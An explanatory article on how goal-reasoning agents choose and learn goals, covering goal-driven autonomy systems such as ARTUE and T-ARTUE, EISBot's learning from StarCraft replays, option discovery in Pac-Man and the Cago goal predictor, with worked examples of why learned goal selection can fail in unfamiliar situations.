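# How AI agents learn which goals to pursue, and why what they learn can fail in new situations

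## What goal selection is and what an agent must know to do it

Goal reasoning is the study of AI agents that deliberate about their own goals and can change them while acting. In most planning software, by contrast, a person supplies a goal, the software finds a series of actions that reaches it, and the goal stays fixed until the job succeeds or fails. Researchers had studied for decades, under several names, how agents could set their own goals before a series of workshops, starting in 2010, established the subject as a distinct field. Many standard examples are set at sea because the US Naval Research Laboratory did much of the early work.

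One of these examples comes from *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011). A ship is carrying cargo to port when signs of a storm appear, so its goal should change to finding shelter. When the storm passes, the ship could resume its delivery, but a nearby vessel is asking for help. A human captain would go to that vessel first, even if the route were open and the cargo intact. An agent commanding the ship has to make the same choice from its sensor data.

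### The goal selector, the planner and the cycle that joins them

The agent has to choose a goal and plan how to reach it. Its goal selector takes in the situation and returns a goal. Its planner takes in that goal, a model of the world and the current state, and returns a sequence of actions. If the goal is shelter, for example, the planner returns a course to a safe harbour. An agent with a superb planner and a poor goal selector would deliver its cargo on time but sail past the sinking ship without helping.

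In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) proposed goal-driven autonomy (GDA), a model of how the two parts work together. With each action, the planner returns an expectation, which describes how the world should look once the agent has carried out that action. After every action, the agent runs through up to four steps.

The first is discrepancy detection, which compares the expected state with the observed state and passes on any difference. If the cargo ship's plan predicts a certain position and unchanged weather, and the sensors report that position plus a lightning strike, the lightning is the discrepancy. Molineaux and colleagues built an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) that lists the facts that appear in only one of the two states and flags any number that differs from its expected value by more than 0.1%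 of the observed one. Vattam, Klenk and colleagues describe this method in a survey for *Goal Reasoning* (2013), a workshop volume edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila.

The next step, explanation, takes the discrepancy and the states around it and returns a hypothesis about the cause. ARTUE looks for hidden facts that would have predicted what it now observes if they had been true a moment earlier. It can infer from the lightning that a storm is approaching, although no sensor has reported one.

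Goal formulation takes in the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state, and returns a new goal, here that the ship be in shelter. Goal management then uses the new goal to update the list of pending goals, and passes one goal to the planner. Shelter moves to the front of the list, and delivery stays on it. When the distress call arrives, the cycle runs again, and goal management has to rank the rescue against the delivery. If the storm is still blowing, it also has to rank the rescue against the ship's own safety, which is a much harder decision.

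Explaining a surprise helps an agent decide whether it needs a new goal, though an agent could also attach goals directly to surprises. Aha (2018), an overview article also titled *Goal Reasoning*, reports a trial in which Aha's group put a GDA agent aboard a small unmanned underwater vehicle and gave it an area to survey. During the survey, a simulated surface vessel passed by. The agent treated its engine noise as a discrepancy, explained it as a vessel within range, and formed no new goal. In some runs the vessel also emitted active sonar pings. The agent then explained the surprise as a hostile vessel, retreated to a safe point, and resumed the survey after the pinging stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay. These results are good evidence that the system runs on a real vehicle with a modest processor, but they don't show that the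 agent could work out for itself how to respond to a ping, because the researchers had defined retreat as the right response in advance.

### Goal-selection knowledge as a function

Everything in the cycle that depends on knowing which goal suits which situation falls under the name goal-selection knowledge. In its simplest form it is a function from situations to goals. If S is the set of situations that the agent could meet and G the set of goals it could adopt, the function is

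F: S → G

and for the cargo ship F would return shelter when a storm is coming, and aid when a nearby vessel is foundering. A formal model by Michael Cox, which Aha summarises, adds the agent's current goal as a second input, so that the same situation can lead to different choices depending on what the agent was already doing.

Aha points out that if someone could give the agent a complete F, with the right goal for every situation it might ever encounter, the agent would have nothing left to reason about. Goal reasoning would become what Aha calls a "(degenerate) retrieval task", in which the agent looks up the situation and reads off the goal. The field exists because nobody can write that table for a rich environment. In the ship simulator that Powell and colleagues used, for example, the record of a single decision point contains between 40 and 70 logical statements. Forty statements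 that could each be true or false already allow more than a trillion combinations.

Apart from the table's size, it can be hard to say what the right entry is. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulated an autonomous ship under urgent orders to return to base. The ship is twenty nautical miles from port when it discovers that a sailor has gone overboard somewhere behind it, and it has enough fuel to backtrack about ten miles and still get home. One way to choose is to weigh the value of a rescue against the value of a safe return. Across 1,000 simulated runs, this produced a trade-off that looked reasonable overall, but in some runs the ship turned for home after it had spotted the sailor. Most people would regard that as abandonment. A different rule, under which the ship may give up a search but never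 leaves a sailor it has found, achieved nearly the same rates of rescue and return. Jones and colleagues did not survey anyone about the scenario and rely on earlier work about how people regard rescue, but the example is persuasive. "Sailor missing" and "sailor in sight" call for different goals, and a designer who only weighed the value of rescue against the value of return could easily leave the distinction out.

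### Rules written by experts, and where they stop

ARTUE avoided the problem of the table by using a set of rules, which its designers called principles. An expert wrote each principle in advance, describing a kind of situation, the goal to form in it, and the goal's importance, given as a fixed intensity level that goal management could use for ranking. A rule is far more compact than a table because it mentions only the facts that matter, so one principle about approaching storms covers every position of every ship on the chart.

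These principles enabled ARTUE to handle three scenarios in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare. One scenario, Iceberg, closely resembles the opening example. The agent is moving cargo when a severe storm begins, and it has to find shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship. Molineaux and colleagues also removed ARTUE's components one at a time and found that each contributed to its performance.

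Powell and colleagues point out that ARTUE cannot respond to situations for which nobody has encoded the goals and their priorities. If the cargo ship had a principle for storms but none for vessels in distress, discrepancy detection would still register a distress call, and explanation might correctly conclude that a ship was sinking. But because nobody had written a principle for this case, goal formulation would send no new goal to the manager, and the cargo ship would continue to port even though most of the agent had worked properly.

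Writing more principles may be the right fix for a narrow task, but each new domain needs a new set, experts are expensive, and the principles are most likely to miss situations the experts did not foresee. Long after ARTUE, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists goal formulation as largely domain-specific. Because of these limits on hand-written principles, researchers turned to agents that learn their goal-selection knowledge, beginning with ARTUE's successor, T-ARTUE, which asks an expert.

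### The vocabulary of learning

In research on learning, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to a choice. The choice may be an action, such as turning ten degrees to port, or a goal. A policy that chooses goals is the function F.

An agent can learn a policy by studying demonstrations, which are records of an expert doing the task, and trying to choose as the expert did. It can also learn by trial and error, using a measure of success called the reward. This is a number the agent receives after its choices, and it tries to collect as much as possible over time. Since a choice may bring reward much later, the agent estimates a Q-value for each choice in each situation, which is the total future reward that should follow. Suppose a designer awards 10 points for delivered cargo and 100 for a rescued crew. When the distress call comes in, sailing on has a Q-value of about 10. Going to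 help might be worth 110, minus something for the risk, because the ship can still deliver its cargo afterwards. A well-trained agent picks the rescue. If the designer had awarded nothing for rescues, an equally well-trained agent would sail on. Vattam and colleagues likewise observe that a person was still indirectly guiding the goal choices of GDA-C, an agent that learned to choose goals this way in a strategy game, because a person wrote its reward function.

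The training distribution is the range of situations the agent met in training and how often each occurred. A situation outside that range is out of distribution. If the cargo ship trained on a thousand voyages with storms and none with a distress call, a distress call is out of distribution. ARTUE formed no goal where no principle applied, and an engineer could find the gap by reading the rules. Many learned goal selectors instead return some goal for any input, which makes them complete in a formal sense. But Aha's F returns the goal that the agent *should* pursue, and training does not guarantee that a learned selector will do the same in situations that training never included.

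### The objection that this is all planning

Paredes and Ruml (2017) argue in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning* that an agent does not need a separate goal selector, because a sufficiently good planner does the same job. Their planner uses hindsight optimisation. The agent does not know everything about the world, so it generates several complete worlds that fit what it has seen. For each action it could take next, it plans ahead in every generated world and averages the results. It takes the action with the best average, observes what happens, and repeats the process.

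They tried this in Harvester World, a small grid game modelled on scenarios that earlier researchers had used to argue for goal reasoning. The agent earns 50 points for delivering food, and loses 1 for each step and 10 for meeting an enemy. In one run the harvester was on its way to food at position 7, came across food at position 4, and took that home instead. In others it brought a defender along before any enemy had appeared, or gave up on food that turned out to be walled in. The program contained only point values, with no list of goals or priorities, even though an observer would say the agent had changed its goal.

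The tests were small, though. Two of the three used a single game each, and Paredes and Ruml did not run a goal-reasoning agent on the same games for comparison. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) went further and tested the planner in 200 random worlds where a Navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines. The planner beat every rival except one that could see the submarines, and it began patrolling without being told to. The comparison again left out ARTUE, and the paper left rescues from sinking ships, the part closest to the cargo ship's dilemma, for future work.

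McKenney and Ruml rightly point out that ARTUE's worse performance without its goal-reasoning component shows little, since taking the carburettor out of an engine does not prove that every engine needs one. Comparisons with outside systems are more informative but harder to interpret. Aha describes a goal-reasoning agent for simulated air combat that won 165 of 200 engagements against an expert-designed opponent and lost 5. The agent also had tools for recognising enemy behaviour and predicting outcomes, so its ability to change goals cannot explain the whole margin.

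If Paredes and Ruml are right, the agent's design would change, but its choices would still depend on what people supply. They accept that an agent must in some sense choose goals. For large tasks they propose several planners at different levels, where an action of the upper planner, such as "rescue survivors", becomes the goal of the lower one. Instead of writing or teaching rules about which goal fits which situation, designers would supply a model of what might happen and a value for each outcome. In McKenney and Ruml's game, someone set the penalty for losing a cargo ship at 80 points and for losing the Navy ship at 40, so the agent should sacrifice itself if that is the only way to save a cargo ship. The planner has the advantage that it can work out consequences no rule-writer foresaw, but it cannot take a drowning crew into account if nobody has assigned a value to their lives, or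 prepare for an event that its model leaves out.

### Why the freedom to change goals needs limits

An agent that is allowed to drop its assigned goal for a rescue might also drop it for a bad reason. One safeguard is to give the agent standing directives that it checks separately from its task. *R-HTN* (2026) compares several such designs, using a zone that the agent must stay out of. One agent reacts once it is inside the zone, a second looks some number of actions ahead to detect whether its plan will enter the zone, and a third rewrites its plan to avoid the zone while still reaching the user's goal. All of these designs need a test for whether a situation violates the directive, which is easy for a zone on a map but much harder for "do not abandon people in danger".

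Aha, who spent years building these agents and is enthusiastic about their uses, calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained." An operator needs some guarantee that when the agent changes its goals, the new ones will be consistent with what the operator intended, even during long periods without contact. Aha saw no easy way to guarantee this in environments where designers cannot predict every situation, and expected the problem to get worse once agents keep learning after deployment.

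## Learning goals from recordings of expert play

If an agent has enough recordings of experts at work, it can learn which goals to pursue without asking anyone. Strategy games are a good source of these recordings. In StarCraft, players gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other, and the game can save each match as a replay. A replay is a demonstration that records what happened and every order the players gave, but not their reasons. A player who constructed a second building for training soldiers may have been planning an attack, expecting one, or just spending spare money.

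Replays give a goal selector many situations to learn from, but not the goals the expert was pursuing in them. The expert could label each action with the goal it served, but someone would first have to list the possible goals, and the labeling would take up the expert time that recordings were supposed to save. Ben Weber, Michael Mateas and Arnav Jhala of the University of California, Santa Cruz, avoided the labeling in a StarCraft agent called EISBot by assuming that the position a player reached later in a match was the one the player had been aiming for earlier.

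### EISBot with hand-written rules

The first version of EISBot to use goal-driven autonomy, described in *Applying Goal-Driven Autonomy to StarCraft* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2010), used hand-written rules for every step of the cycle and learned nothing from replays. Five kinds of event counted as discrepancies: a new type of enemy unit, a new type of enemy building, a new enemy base, an attack, and a shift in the relative size of the two armies. Other rules linked discrepancies to seven possible explanations, and explanations to goals. For example, if EISBot saw a lurker egg, it concluded that the opponent was preparing units that can hide, and formed the goal of building units that can detect them. It could hold one strategic, one economic and one tactical goal at once, so it could expand its economy during an attack but not attack two places at the same time.

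This version played 300 games against StarCraft's built-in opponent, 20 against each of the game's three races on each of five maps, and won 73% of them. It did best against Terran (86%), for which the built-in opponent always follows the same script. It won 69% against Zerg and 64% against Protoss, which often caught it with well-timed early attacks. It also played 100 games against people on a competitive server and won 37, enough to outrank 48% of the server's players. Twice, a person who had beaten EISBot lost the next game to it. Weber and colleagues present this as the best illustration of its ability to adapt, though two games are weak evidence.

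The 73% win rate reflects the whole player, and much of a StarCraft player has nothing to do with choosing goals. EISBot won 85% of its games on a map with a short distance between the bases and no ramps, but only 58% on one with a long distance and ramps that are easy to defend. This was partly because it had no good way to move its units as a group, which a better goal selector would not have fixed. The experiments also did not test EISBot without goal reasoning, so they don't show how many of its wins came from changing goals.

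The rules also limited EISBot to five overall strategies, such as massing cheap close-range fighters or building an air fleet. It could switch between them when it discovered what the opponent was doing. Weber and colleagues suggested learning from demonstrations as a way to formulate new goals.

### Case-based goal formulation

Case-based goal formulation uses stored examples, called cases, that each pair a past situation with the goal chosen in it. Replays don't state players' goals, so the method uses a later state of the same game as the goal. The project's web page, *EISBot*, describes this as inferring that players intended to reach the states they later reached.

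To compare states, the agent has to describe each one as a list of numbers, such as how many units and buildings of each type a player has. Let s be the agent's current state. The agent then forms a goal in four steps:

1. It searches the recordings for the stored state q that is most similar to s.
2. It looks n actions ahead in the same recording and finds the state q′.
3. It subtracts q from q′, which gives the change the expert made over those n actions.
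4. It adds that change to its own state, so that the goal is g = s + (q′ − q).

The planner takes g as input and finds a way to reach it. The table shows the arithmetic for n = 6, with invented numbers. Gateways are buildings that train soldiers, zealots fight at close range, and dragoons shoot from a distance.

| | Workers | Gateways | Zealots | Dragoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current state, s | 20 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
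| Most similar stored state, q | 19 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Six actions later, q′ | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Expert's change, q′ − q | +2 | +1 | 0 | +3 |
| Agent's goal, g | 22 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A simple way to measure similarity is to add up the differences in each column, which puts q at a distance of 2 from the agent's state. A stored state with 30 workers, one gateway, no zealots and three dragoons would be at a distance of 18, so the agent would not choose it. In the recording it picks, the expert was moving from close-range fighters to ranged ones, and the agent now aims to do the same. If it had adopted q′ as its goal, it would have trained a fifth zealot only because the expert already had five. Adding the difference between q and q′ to its own state makes the agent copy only what the expert changed.

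The choice of n matters a lot. Suppose the expert's first two actions were to add a worker and a gateway. With n = 2, the agent's goal is 21 workers, three gateways, four zealots and no dragoons. This is close to copying the expert move by move, and the goal leaves out the switch to dragoons, which was the reason for the new gateway. But the agent will reach this goal quickly and then search again from its new state, so it can respond soon after the game changes.

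With n = 15, the expert might have added six workers, two gateways and seven dragoons, which gives a goal of 26 workers, four gateways, four zealots and seven dragoons. Now the agent can see where the strategy leads, and its planner can find a better order for the steps. But the agent's game has also had more time to diverge from the expert's. The expert may have built the last four dragoons because a scout had spotted enemy aircraft, and the agent's opponent may not have any. A larger n therefore captures more of the expert's purpose, but also more decisions that only made sense in the expert's game.

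The assumption that players intended the states they reached is also sometimes false. Players make mistakes and have bad luck, and a state they reached by accident looks the same in the data as one they planned. If the data include only living units, a player who loses four zealots in an ambush will seem to have wanted four fewer zealots. Counting every unit the player ever trained would correct for those losses, but not for an expert's mistake in choosing which units to train.

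Even so, case-based goal formulation is an advance over a fixed list of strategies. An earlier method of Weber's learned from replays to recognise an opponent's strategy, but according to *EISBot* it worked only for strategies that the developers already knew about. Case-based goal formulation doesn't need anyone to list or name the strategies. If one expert in the collection once tried an unusual mixture of units from a position like the agent's, the agent can try it too.

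### Learning what to expect from the opponent

In 2012, Weber, Mateas and Jhala extended the approach to more of the cycle in *Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy*. To reduce the need for hand-written rules, they had the new EISBot learn its expectations and explanations, as well as its goals, from expert demonstrations.

It could do this because the same search works for either side of the game. If the agent replaces s with what it knows of the opponent's army, the search forecasts what the opponent will have n actions later, and the agent uses this forecast as an expectation. Suppose the recordings suggest that an opponent in this position will train more foot soldiers, but a scout then finds a building that produces aircraft. To explain this discrepancy, the agent has to work out what the opponent now intends. It can then formulate a strategy in response. The 2010 version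 ran the same five detectors throughout every game, whatever strategy the agent was following. By contrast, an expectation drawn from replays depends on how the match has gone so far, so the same enemy building could be a surprise in one game and expected in another.

*Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy* reports that adding the goal-driven autonomy model to the agent greatly improved its win rate. This suggests that the cycle contributes to winning, which the 73% win rate from 2010 did not establish. The result is weaker evidence about learning, because it compares the agent with one that lacks the cycle, rather than one whose cycle an expert wrote by hand. It therefore doesn't show that replays are a better source of goals than the 2010 rules. The clearest benefit of the learned version is that it needed less hand-written knowledge about the game.

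The learned part of the player also did only some of the work. It chose strategies and monitored their progress, while a large hand-written program handled most of the economy and combat. Weber's doctoral thesis, summarised in the Expressive Intelligence Studio's *Dissertation*, rates the finished EISBot as a competitive amateur based on its games against people. By then it also had a component that estimated where unseen enemy units had gone and another that predicted the opponent's behaviour, so the rating applies to the whole system.

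### Goals behind unexpected decisions

Case-based goal formulation always looks n actions ahead, even if the expert's purpose changed sooner. If n is 15 and the expert achieved one aim after nine actions and then turned to another, the inferred goal mixes the two. In *Learning Options from Demonstrations*, Tamassia, Zambetta and colleagues tried to find the points where the purpose changed.

One algorithm works backwards through a recording, starting with the final state as the expert's assumed goal. At each decision, it calculates the best action for reaching the current goal. If the expert took that action, the algorithm keeps the goal. Otherwise, it takes the state immediately after the expert's action as the new goal and continues backwards. Each decision adds one to the count of the goal that accounts for it, and the goals with the highest counts are worth keeping.

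Suppose a recording shows the cargo ship leaving its route, coming alongside a sinking vessel, and then sailing to port. The algorithm reads the recording backwards. The last leg fits the goal of reaching port, but the move that brought the ship alongside the vessel doesn't, because it led away from port. Without being told that ships sometimes rescue people, the algorithm infers that being alongside the vessel was also a goal, which explains the rest of the detour.

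The method requires a competent expert, because the algorithm treats a blunder as evidence of a hidden goal. It is also exact only when each action has a single possible result. When chance plays a part, a surprising decision may lead to a state the expert never wanted. Tamassia and colleagues describe their use of this state as a heuristic that seems to work well in practice.

The researchers tested the algorithm on Pac-Man, in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a special capsule makes the ghosts vulnerable for a while. Two of the four experts were programs that played 1,000 games each, one cautious and one that went after capsules and vulnerable ghosts. The other two were members of the research team, who played 30 games each. The algorithm extracted the four most common goals from each expert's recordings. For each goal, it then computed an option, a ready-made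 routine for reaching that goal that an agent can select like a single move.

A learning agent then played 3,000 games by trial and error with these options available, and the researchers repeated this 200 times for each set. For comparison, they ran agents with no options and agents with four hand-written options from an earlier study that had asked people to list useful sub-tasks: go to the nearest food, capsule or ghost, or avoid the nearest ghost. After training, the agents with goals inferred from recordings scored higher than those with the hand-written options. Agents with options from the more aggressive program also outscored those with no options by about 2.1 standard deviations, a very large effect.

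While the agents were still learning, however, the hand-written options did better. This is a weakness, because a major reason for giving an agent options is to help it early on, when it plays badly. Two of the four experts were the researchers themselves, who knew what the algorithm was designed to find, although the other two were programs that could not have adjusted their play to suit it.

The recordings have a smaller role here than in EISBot. They provide a set of goals to choose from, but the agent learns from the game's score when to choose each one.

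### Networks that predict the goal

Researchers can also train a neural network to predict the expert's choice directly from the situation. When the choice is an action, this is called behaviour cloning. The network receives the states from the demonstrations and learns to give a high probability to the action the expert took in each. The best-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that a small error can carry the agent into states the expert never visited, where further errors are more likely. *Learning from Observation*, a survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), describes another weakness. Copying actions makes sense only if the learner and the expert have the same actions available, with the same effects, so a slow robot cannot learn to imitate a fast one this way.

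Goals are easier to copy than actions. For example, a slow ship can't follow a fast ship's course minute by minute, but it can still go to the same wreck. In 2016, Bonanno and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert's choice of subgoal in the building game Minecraft. Such a network is a learned version of F, and unlike case-based goal formulation, it doesn't have to search a library of recordings each time it needs a goal. But it can learn to copy the expert's choices of subgoal only if the training data include them, so this method again requires labels.

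A recent method called Cago (Capability-Aware Goal Sampling) gets its labels in much the same way as EISBot, from what happened later in the recording. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, use the very last state as the goal. They train a network P, the goal predictor, on every state in every demonstration, and adjust it to make the average of

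‖P(s_t) − s_L‖²

as small as possible. Here s_t is the state at step t, s_L is the state in which that demonstration ended, and the expression is the squared distance between the predicted ending and the real one. A second network takes the current state and a goal, and returns an action. When the trained robot faces a new arrangement of objects, the first network predicts what the finished job will look like and the second tries to bring it about.

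The second network is harder to train, because an untrained robot has almost no chance of reaching the end of a long task. Cago therefore counts how often the robot has come close to each state in each demonstration. It finds the furthest state that the robot has reached often enough, for example 100 times, and picks a practice goal at random from the steps just before and after it. Once the robot reaches that goal or runs out of time to do so, a behaviour-cloning network takes over for the rest of the attempt and explores further along the expert's route. As the robot improves, the practice goals move towards the end of the demonstration. The attempts also train a model of how the world responds to actions. The second network gets most of its practice inside this model, where it earns more reward the fewer steps it seems to be from its goal.

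Duan and colleagues tested Cago on 11 simulated robot tasks, such as putting an object on a shelf, hammering a nail, and inserting a peg into a hole. The robot had only 10 demonstrations of each task, or 20 for the three hardest, and was then tested on 100 starting arrangements not seen in training. On the five tasks from the MetaWorld collection, Cago learned faster and finished with a higher success rate than any method it was compared with. On three tasks with a dexterous robot hand, another method, MoDem, improved faster at first, but Cago finished ahead. On the three hardest tasks, only Cago achieved high success rates. A version that used small camera images instead of exact measurements did about as well as the original.

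To find out what was responsible, the researchers removed parts of the system on three of the tasks. Performance dropped considerably when the robot always practised on the final goal or moved on to harder goals according to a fixed timetable. Removing the behaviour-cloning explorer also hurt performance. These trials left the goal predictor in place, so they support Cago's way of practising more than its way of predicting goals. A practical drawback is that each training attempt has to begin from the exact starting arrangement of one of the demonstrations, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with real objects on a real table.

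The predictor also has an easier job than the captain of the cargo ship, because each test uses the same task as training and changes only the arrangement of the objects. The network has to predict where the peg will end up, but not whether inserting it is still the right thing to do. Training it on demonstrations with different purposes would create a new problem, because predicting the average minimises squared error. If half the recorded ships in the same situation went to a northern harbour and half to a southern one, the best prediction by this measure would be midway between them, which could be open sea. EISBot avoids this mistake because it follows one recording at a time, so it would at least head for one of the harbours.

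## Learning goals from questions and expert criticism

EISBot learned from replays, so it could not ask players which states they wanted to reach. If it mistook a state that a player had reached by accident for one the player wanted, nothing in the replays could correct the mistake. T-ARTUE (Trainable ARTUE), which Powell and colleagues built in 2011, learns instead from an expert who is available during training. The agent can ask the expert which goal to pursue, and the expert can review its choices afterwards and correct them.

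Asking an expert has two advantages over learning from recordings. The expert names the goal, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from what happened later. The questions also arise in situations caused by the agent's own mistakes, such as being caught in open water after ignoring the first signs of a storm. Recordings of competent captains would rarely include such situations.

T-ARTUE follows the same cycle as ARTUE, but instead of hand-written principles it uses a library of cases, which is empty when training begins.

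### How the agent and the expert communicate

During training, a simulator presents T-ARTUE with a series of naval situations. When the agent has to choose a goal and none of its cases fits well, it can send the expert a goal selection query. The query describes the current situation in full, including the position and velocity of every known vessel, and lists the types of goal the planner can accept. The expert must reply with a single goal, such as getting ship1 into shelter, and its level of importance.

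Researchers call this active learning because the learner decides when to ask. In most active learning, the learner also decides what to ask about, and it can search a large pool of examples for the most informative one. T-ARTUE can only usefully ask about its current situation, because the simulator determines the order of events and the agent doesn't know what is coming. The list of goal types also limits what the expert can teach. For example, an expert can teach the agent when to help a vessel in distress only if the planner already has some way of giving help.

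Once the agent has several cases with the same goal, it can look for what they have in common and ask the expert to confirm a general rule. Suppose it sees signs of another storm and recalls that the expert chose shelter on similar occasions. It describes the current situation and proposes one or more rules, such as "if there are signs of a storm, get ship1 into shelter". The expert confirms any that are right or, if none are, supplies a goal, as in the first kind of query. A confirmed rule is more useful than a single answer because it can improve the agent's response to every later storm.

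The expert can also begin the conversation. After a training run, the expert asks the agent to justify its choices over some period, and the agent lists the situations it met and the goals it selected. The expert then marks the mistakes and gives the correct goals. In an example from Powell and colleagues, the agent has learned to resume its delivery after a storm passes, and it does so while a nearby vessel, ship2, is asking for assistance. The agent does not recognise the request as an important difference, so it has no reason to ask about it. It learns of the mistake only because the expert saw it happen and later points it out in the list.

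### Cases and similarity

Each of T-ARTUE's cases consists of a problem and a solution. The problem records the situation, the discrepancy that prompted the choice of goal, and the agent's explanation of that discrepancy. The solution records the goal and its importance, or intensity. EISBot described situations as lists of numbers, but T-ARTUE uses short logical statements called facts, such as "there are signs of a storm" or "the x-coordinate of helicopter1 is 35".

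A problem contains 40 to 70 facts, but usually one to five are enough to identify when the goal applies. Most of the others record where vessels and aircraft happened to be. The expert tells the agent the right goal but not which facts made it right, so the agent has to work that out.

It does this by giving every fact in every case a weight, which starts at 1. The weights belong to the individual case, so the position of a submarine can count heavily in a case about hunting it and hardly at all in a case about a storm. To compare the present situation p with a stored case c, the agent calculates

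similarity(p, c) = (total weight of the facts in c that are also true in p) ÷ (total weight of all the facts in c)

which gives a number between 0 and 1. If a case has 50 facts, all with a weight of 1, and 20 of them hold now, the similarity is 0.4. The agent then adjusts this number for the intensity of the case's goal. Powell and colleagues designed the adjustment so that a case with an important goal but a poor match cannot override one with a less important goal and a good match. Finally, the agent takes the goal of the highest-scoring case and passes it to goal management.

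The agent asks the expert with a probability of one minus the score of the best case in its library, so with a score of 0.9 it asks about one time in ten. When the library is empty, the agent always asks, which is how it gets its first case.

The agent therefore treats similarity to a stored case as confidence, but similarity can be high when confidence is unwarranted. The formula counts only the facts in the stored case, so a fact that is true now but missing from the case doesn't lower the score. Suppose every fact in a stored case about delivering cargo is true again, but ship2 has also sent a distress call. The similarity is still 1. Leaving aside the adjustment for intensity, the agent would continue to port, with zero probability of asking a question. The distress call can change the choice only if another case that includes such a call gets a higher score.

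### From cases to rules

To find out which facts matter, T-ARTUE compares cases that have the same goal. It uses Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations that occur often in a set of records. Shops can use it to find products that customers tend to buy together.

Suppose the agent has three cases in which the expert told it to seek shelter. Apriori starts with single facts and keeps those that appear in at least three cases. "There are signs of a storm" and "ship1 is carrying cargo" appear in all three, so it keeps both. The helicopter was on deck in only two, so Apriori drops that fact, along with nearly every position and speed. It then counts pairs of the remaining facts, then groups of three, and so on until no larger group is common enough. A combination can't be more common than its rarest fact, so Apriori saves a great deal of work by skipping any combination that includes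 a dropped fact.

The largest surviving group becomes the "if" part of a rule and the shared goal becomes the "then" part. Here the agent would propose that when there are signs of a storm and ship1 is carrying cargo, ship1 should take shelter. The three-case requirement means the agent can't generalise about storms until it has collected three examples of seeking shelter.

If the expert confirms the rule, the agent finds every stored case that matches it and adjusts the weights in those cases by gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that reduces an error fastest. The error is the squared difference between a fact's weight and the probability that the fact appears in the rules the expert has confirmed. Weights therefore end up near 1 for facts that appear in all of those rules and near 0 for facts that appear in none. The learning rate, which scales each step, is 0.6.

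### A storm the agent fails to recognise

This example uses invented numbers to follow the whole process through one storm. The agent has a storm case with 50 facts: the signs of a storm, the cargo on ship1, and 48 positions, courses and speeds. It also has a 50-fact case from a calm day when a passing fishing boat surprised it and the expert told it to continue its delivery.

A new storm approaches, but every vessel is in a different place than in the stored storm case. Only two facts in that case still hold, so its similarity is 2 ÷ 50, or 0.04. Several vessels happen to be where they were on the calm day, so 20 facts in the calm-weather case hold and its similarity is 0.40. The agent picks the calm-weather case. It then has a 60% chance of asking the expert and a 40% chance of sailing into the storm, even though its stored storm case contains the right response.

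Suppose the agent does ask, both in this storm and in another. It then has three cases and uses them to propose its rule about storms and cargo, which the expert confirms. In the storm cases, the two facts in the rule keep their weights of 1, and the weights of the other 48 facts fall to 0.01 each. The table shows what happens if the next storm resembles the stored cases in the same way, without the adjustment for intensity.

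| | Storm case before the rule | Storm case after the rule | Calm-weather case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the facts that hold now | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Weight of all facts in the case | 50 | 2.48 | 50 |
| Similarity | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Goal | Shelter | Shelter | Delivery |

The agent now chooses shelter, and the chance that it will ask first falls to 19%.

The rule is still imperfect, because an empty ship also needs shelter from a storm. All three storms arrived while ship1 was loaded, so Apriori could not distinguish a cause from a coincidence. If a storm arrives when the ship is empty, the weight of the matching facts drops from 2 to 1 and the similarity of the storm case falls to about 0.40, so a calm-weather case could easily score higher again. A careful expert might have spotted the problem and rejected the rule, but it would be easy to approve because it gave the right goal in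 every storm so far.

### Criticising the goal and criticising the reason

Expert criticism can deal with this kind of error directly. After a run, the agent shows the expert its choices and the facts that influenced each one. The expert can recommend a different goal or say that the agent chose the right goal for the wrong reason.

Powell and colleagues describe an agent that chooses the wrong goal in a scenario where ship1 has to rescue a sinking vessel, ship2, and then continue to port. At first, the agent doesn't recognise when the rescue is over, so it keeps choosing the rescue. Its cases about heading for port may not include the fact that ship2 is now safe, or may give that fact too little weight. When the expert supplies the correct goal, the agent looks for differences between the current situation and the case it used, turns them into rules, and adjusts its weights to fit. The expert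 doesn't check these rules immediately, but can correct their effects after a later run.

In another example, the agent correctly chooses the goal of seeking shelter, but it bases the choice on the helicopter's coordinates (x = 35, y = 49) as well as signs of a storm. The helicopter's position should have no influence, so the expert marks the signs of a storm as the only relevant fact. The agent creates a rule from that fact alone and updates its weights as before. An expert could remove the cargo from the rule about shelter in the same way.

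This second kind of criticism is valuable because the fault doesn't show in the agent's behaviour at first. Someone who only watched the ship would see it turn for shelter as the storm approached and conclude it had learned the lesson. The error would show up later, when a storm arrived while the helicopter was somewhere else. To catch it earlier, the expert has to read the agent's reasons as well as watch its choices, which takes more time and some familiarity with how the agent represents the world.

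An untrained agent makes many mistakes, so adding a case for each correction would soon fill the library with near-duplicates. T-ARTUE therefore tries to generalise from the goals it receives through criticism, as it does from the answers to its questions.

### Two naval scenarios

Powell and colleagues tested T-ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, the Navy training simulator they had used for ARTUE. Officers had used the simulator since 2008 on a course at the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, where they commanded ships, planes and helicopters in missions written by instructors. In *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*, Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues (2009) describe how they connected software agents to the simulator so that an agent could take the trainee's place. Like a trainee, the agent did not know where submarines were or which ships were hostile.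 Its computer-controlled opponents were not very clever. They tended to follow preset paths until they came within range of one of the trainee's ships, and might then fire a torpedo.

The two test scenarios were Iceberg, with the storm and sinking ship that ARTUE had faced, and Sub Hunt. In the original ARTUE version of Sub Hunt, as McKenney and Ruml describe it, the agent seeks and destroys a submarine while sweeping the mines the submarine lays. T-ARTUE also had to respond to a ship in distress.

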